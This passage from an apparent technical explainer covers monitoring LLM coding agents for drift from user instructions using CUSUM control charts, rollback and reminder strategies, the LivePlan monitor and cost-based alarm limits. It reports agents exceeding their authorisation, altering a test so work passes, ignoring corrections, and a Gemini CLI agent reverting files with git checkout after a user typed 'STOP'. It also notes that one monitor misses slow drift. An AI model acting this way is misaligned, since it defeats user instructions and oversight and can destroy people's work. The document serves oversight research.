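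*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the first action that exceeds an agent's authorisation during multi-step tool use. About 38% of its 648 tasks involve IT and cloud systems. The dataset includes only tasks in which at least two of eight runs drifted, so it could provide examples of drift but not a realistic estimate of how often drift occurs.

A more direct approach is to create the drift. *SWE-Shift* continues a recorded coding session in several ways from the same point, and its checks reject work that no longer meets a requirement still in force, even if the original tests pass. A tester could use this design to compare two continuations after a context compaction, one with a complete summary and one with a summary that omits a rule. Both would share their earlier steps, so a difference between their scores couldn't come from the task or the reference period.

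The tester would need to record both the step at which the summary lost the rule and the step at which the agent first broke it. Measuring the delay from the omission would penalize the chart for steps in which nothing had visibly gone wrong. Some continuations should lose rules one at a time over many compactions. Dubey's monitor caught most abrupt changes of goal but missed the slow ones, so a test with only sudden omissions would probably overstate how well a chart detects ordinary drift.

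## Acting on an alarm, and the cost of a false one

An alarm means that the scores have fallen further than chance usually explains. It does not show what the agent did wrong, or whether it did anything wrong. The user, or a program acting for them, has to find the steps to review, compare them with the instructions and choose a response. A hasty response can disrupt an agent that was working properly.

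### Finding where the drift began

The reviewer can start reading at the CUSUM's estimated start of the drift, which is the step after the sum was last zero. JMP's *Statistical Details for Shift Detection* (2026), a help page for a statistics program, uses the same definition. In the eleven-score example, the review would cover steps 3 to 11.

This rule gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of the change point if the shift is the size the chart assumes. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) shows that the most likely change point is where the running total of log-likelihood ratios is lowest. The CUSUM is at zero whenever that total reaches a new low, so its last zero marks the lowest point. If the size of the shift is unknown, it can be estimated along with the change point, which in the example also gives step 3. Pignatiello and Samuel (2001) compared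 the maximum-likelihood estimate with the estimates built into CUSUM and EWMA charts, and recommend the maximum-likelihood estimate after an alarm from either chart.

The estimate can easily be off by a few steps. The evidence is 5.1 for a start at step 3, 4.8 for step 2, 4.7 for step 4 and 3.9 for step 6, so the scores are only about three times as probable if the drift started at step 3 as if it started at step 6. If the real shift is smaller than the allowance, the sum keeps returning to zero after the drift begins, and the last zero comes too late to mark the start. The review should therefore begin some way before the estimated start.

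A coding agent's trouble may not have a single starting point. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent many times from intermediate points of its own failed runs and recorded how often it still solved the task. In 30 of 47 failures, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps instead of collapsing at one. The largest single drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, usually before the agent had edited anything. Four judging models read the runs and looked for the first mistake, but only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. These runs failed their tasks and did not necessarily drift, but the result is a reason not to let a second model pick out the step where a run went wrong.

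### Comparing the work with the instructions

The reviewer needs the user's current rules verbatim and a list of every file change and command since shortly before the estimated start. In the refactoring example, comparing the repository then and now would show the altered test. Scripts can repeat their checks on both versions, and a second model can assess the remaining rules one at a time. Asking a model to find any mistake is risky, because the newest judges in Shen and colleagues' study reported one in 8 of 10 successful runs.

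The findings determine both the response and what happens to the chart:

| Finding | Response | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| No broken rule, but harder work or a new phase | Continue | Reset it and correct the expected values |
| The user changed the instruction | Continue | Update the rule and reset its chart |
| A broken rule, with little work built on the violation | Remind the agent of the rule | Reset it after the repair |
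| A broken rule, with much work built on the violation | Roll back and restate the rule | Reset it after the rollback |
| An unclear rule, or a next action that nobody can undo | Pause and ask the user | Leave it as it is until the user decides |

Waiting for the agent to correct itself sometimes works. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents using desktop programs and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps, although one recovery took 78. Among command-line coding agents, *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. But an agent that breaks an instruction often gets no error message, as it would after a failed command. By the time a CUSUM raises an alarm, the agent will also have fixed many of the errors it can fix quickly,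 so those that remain are probably harder for it to correct.

A reminder takes few resources and keeps the work, and in Wang and colleagues' email experiment it prevented more than half of the violations. But reminders can fail. Nanda and colleagues studied cases where an agent did not recover after a correction by Wink, and found that the agent had ignored the correction in 37% of them. An agent that follows a reminder may still leave the faulty work in place unless the reminder includes an instruction to repair it.

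Rolling back removes that work, but the agent must then redo some of it. This may take less time than expected. In a pilot with coding agents, *RippleCP* (2026) found that a task's first checkpoint protected 156.5 seconds of work but saved only 100 seconds after a failure, since an agent that starts again does not retrace every step. Shen and colleagues replaced runs whose chance of success had collapsed with 240 restarts, each on a reduced step budget. The restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. They also found a median of six steps between the largest drop in a run's chance of success and the point at which that chance fell below 15% for good. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 7.1 takes over 14 steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation, so its alarm may come too late for a reminder to help but still in time for a rollback.

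The program that runs the agent should perform the rollback, using a checkpoint that the program itself saved. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) describes a user of Gemini CLI who typed "STOP" when the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, but then ran `git checkout` to revert its changes without checking for unsaved work. Of the study's 30 public incidents, users' interventions fully contained the problem in 6 and partly contained it in 8.

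Some monitors choose among several responses automatically. *Cadence* (2026) allows a coding agent's next action but adds advice if the deviation is minor, and discards the action if the agent is stuck or about to make things worse. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains small models to allow an action, redirect it or pause for human help, and reports that task completion improved by up to 14% on one benchmark and up to 10% on another.

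### When to reset the chart

Resetting the chart to zero discards the evidence behind the alarm. Lau and Gandy note that in the factories for which Page designed the CUSUM, the restart coincides with the repair of the machine. If the user resets the chart but the agent keeps drifting, the chart needs its full detection delay again before the next alarm, and the session looks healthy until then. The next alarm also dates the drift too late, because the chart's last zero can't be earlier than the reset. A review that starts at that zero skips the older violations.

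After a repair, the user can restart the sum at half the limit, the head start described earlier, to learn quickly if the repair failed. Before the repair, the chart should keep running with an upper boundary on the sum, as Lau and Gandy recommend for processes that nobody can reset. After 100 steps at one standard deviation below normal, an unbounded sum would reach about 50, and the agent would have to work normally for about 86 steps before the sum fell below the limit of 7.1. With a boundary at twice the limit, this would take about 14 steps.

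### LivePlan: intervention on real coding tasks

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* provides the best evidence on interrupting coding agents. It tests a monitor called LivePlan on repairs to real software. Before each new action runs, LivePlan uses fixed rules, not a control chart, to check the sequence of the agent's actions for patterns, and it gives advice only when a rule matches. It blocks the action for the most serious problems, such as submitting a repair without testing it or looping. For less serious ones, such as spending more than seven consecutive steps in one phase, it lets the action proceed with a comment.

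The advice is either a stock message or a recommendation from a second model, which LivePlan consults at most once every five steps. LivePlan also blocks at most five actions in a row, so a mistaken rule can't stall the agent forever.

The researchers compared LivePlan with the unassisted agent on both benchmarks, and on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro also with an adviser that read the run every five steps:

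| Benchmark and agent's model | Unassisted | Adviser every five steps | LivePlan | Added cost of LivePlan per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% | $0.10 |
| Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% | $0.26 |
| Pro, MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% | $0.00 |
| Verified, DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2% | – | 49.4% | $0.04 |
| Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | – | 48.4% | $0.12 |
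| Verified, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.2% | – | 79.2% | −$0.05 |

Across the three models on SWE-bench Pro, the five-step adviser rescued 99 failed tasks and LivePlan rescued 92. But the five-step adviser also spoiled 44 tasks that the unassisted agents had solved, while LivePlan spoiled only 11. Most of LivePlan's advantage therefore came from spoiling fewer tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, LivePlan rescued 152 tasks and spoiled 26. The researchers read the spoiled runs and concluded that the advice was nearly always right but the agent failed to carry it out.

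Some of these changes are due to chance, since an agent does not solve the same tasks on every attempt. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks where two unassisted runs had the same outcome, LivePlan's gains were smaller, at 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 percentage points. The advising models were also stronger than the agents they advised, which would help regardless of when they gave advice.

LivePlan's "behavioural drift" is a departure from a plan of work, not from the user's specification. Its alerts are also common. On SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan consulted the second model in 83% to 94% of runs. The trial shows that well-timed advice can help coding agents, but doesn't show that a CUSUM would time it well.

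### What to tell the agent after a rollback

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* compares several ways of restarting a failed run. The agent's task was to look up figures and add them. Dubey took 55 runs that had ended in a wrong answer, rolled each back to its last fact-gathering step, and let the agent continue from there. As a control, some restarts received no new instruction, so any recovery in those restarts came from resampling alone.

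| Instruction after the rollback | Runs recovered | p-value against resampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (resampling) | 16% | – |
| Which check failed | 45% | 0.0005 |
| A general request to check again | 36% | 0.035 |
| What the check found, with figures | 36% | 0.019 |
| Use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 |

A fifth, adaptive policy recovered 21% (p = 0.61). With five comparisons, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.01, and only naming the failed check meets that threshold. But the trial compared each policy only with resampling, so it does not establish that naming the check works better than a general request to look again. More detailed messages brought no visible benefit, even though 26 of the 55 contained the correct total.

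Telling the agent which check it had failed took 6.4 model calls per recovered run, compared with 14.7 for resampling. It raised the success rate across all 120 runs in the trial from 52% to 73%, and it spoiled no correct runs because the checks hadn't flagged any. In a separate test with injected faults, a retry fixed four of five cases of goal drift but no other type of fault. A coding monitor could use the same method by telling the agent that it has broken the rule against changing tests, though nobody has tried this on specification drift.

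### What each error costs

A false alarm wastes little money or time if it only leads to a check by a second model. LivePlan's adviser cost $0.01 to $0.06 per task and took about 6 to 40 seconds. Restarting a sound run is far worse, because a fresh run of the same task often fails. Shen and colleagues put the loss at 0.46 of a solved task.

Even a gentle correction can spoil good work. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, used a small model to predict failure in question answering and other tasks, with an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the program either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to 38% on HotpotQA when the program undid actions. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without help, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of sound runs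 that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

pr − (1 − p)d

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d).

The same arithmetic applies to alarms if p is the share that are real. In the earlier example where one session in ten drifts, that share is 64% at a session false-alarm probability of 5%, and 20% at a probability of 35%. Correcting the agent after every alarm helps on balance only if d is less than about 1.8 times r in the first case, or about a quarter of r in the second. Vasudev and colleagues advise measuring d and r on 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention, before switching it on.

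False alarms also use up the user's attention. If four alarms in five are false, a sensible developer will soon stop reading them and miss the real ones. The trials of LivePlan and Dubey's repairs involved no users, so they didn't measure this effect.

The harm from missed drift grows with every step, because the agent uses tokens on work that somebody will have to find, remove and redo, and later steps may depend on that work. This account excludes irreversible actions, which a script should block.

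### From prices to an alarm limit

Manufacturers have long set control limits by cost. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) traces the approach to a model that Duncan published in 1956. For a coding agent, suppose that one in ten 400-step sessions drifts by one standard deviation, early enough for the chart to detect it. Let one step of undetected drift cost 1 and a false alarm cost F, so F is the ratio of the two prices. The expected cost of a session is then

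0.9 × F × (false-alarm probability) + 0.1 × (detection delay)

For k = 0.5, Siegmund's formulas give a false-alarm probability of about 200e^(−b) when false alarms are rare, and a delay of about 2(b − 1) steps, where b = h + 1.166. A slightly higher limit saves 180Fe^(−b) per unit of h in false alarms and adds 0.2 in delay. The cost is lowest where these are equal, at e^b = 900F, which gives

h ≈ 5.6 + ln F

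The table shows the limits that minimise the cost, calculated without the approximation for rare alarms. The examples in the first column are rough guesses at what each price might represent.

| Price of a false alarm, in steps of undetected drift | Best h | Session false-alarm probability | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a quick check by a second model) | 5.4 | 25% | 11 steps |
| 10 (a correction that disturbs the agent) | 7.9 | 2% | 16 steps |
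| 100 (an interruption of a busy developer) | 10.2 | 0.2% | 21 steps |

Each tenfold rise in the ratio raises the best limit by about 2.3 and the delay by nearly five steps. The limit of 7.1 used earlier, with its 5% false-alarm probability, is best if a false alarm does as much harm as four or five steps of drift. The limit should also be higher when drift is rarer, by another 2.4 if only one session in a hundred drifts.

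Smaller shifts lower the best limit, because raising the limit delays their detection much more. For a shift of half a standard deviation and a price of 10, the best limit is 5.8 instead of 7.9, with a false-alarm probability of about 17%.

Because the best limit depends on what an alarm triggers, one CUSUM can have two limits. When the sum passes 5.4, a script or second model checks the recent work against the rules. The user gets an alert only if that check finds a violation or the sum passes 10.2.
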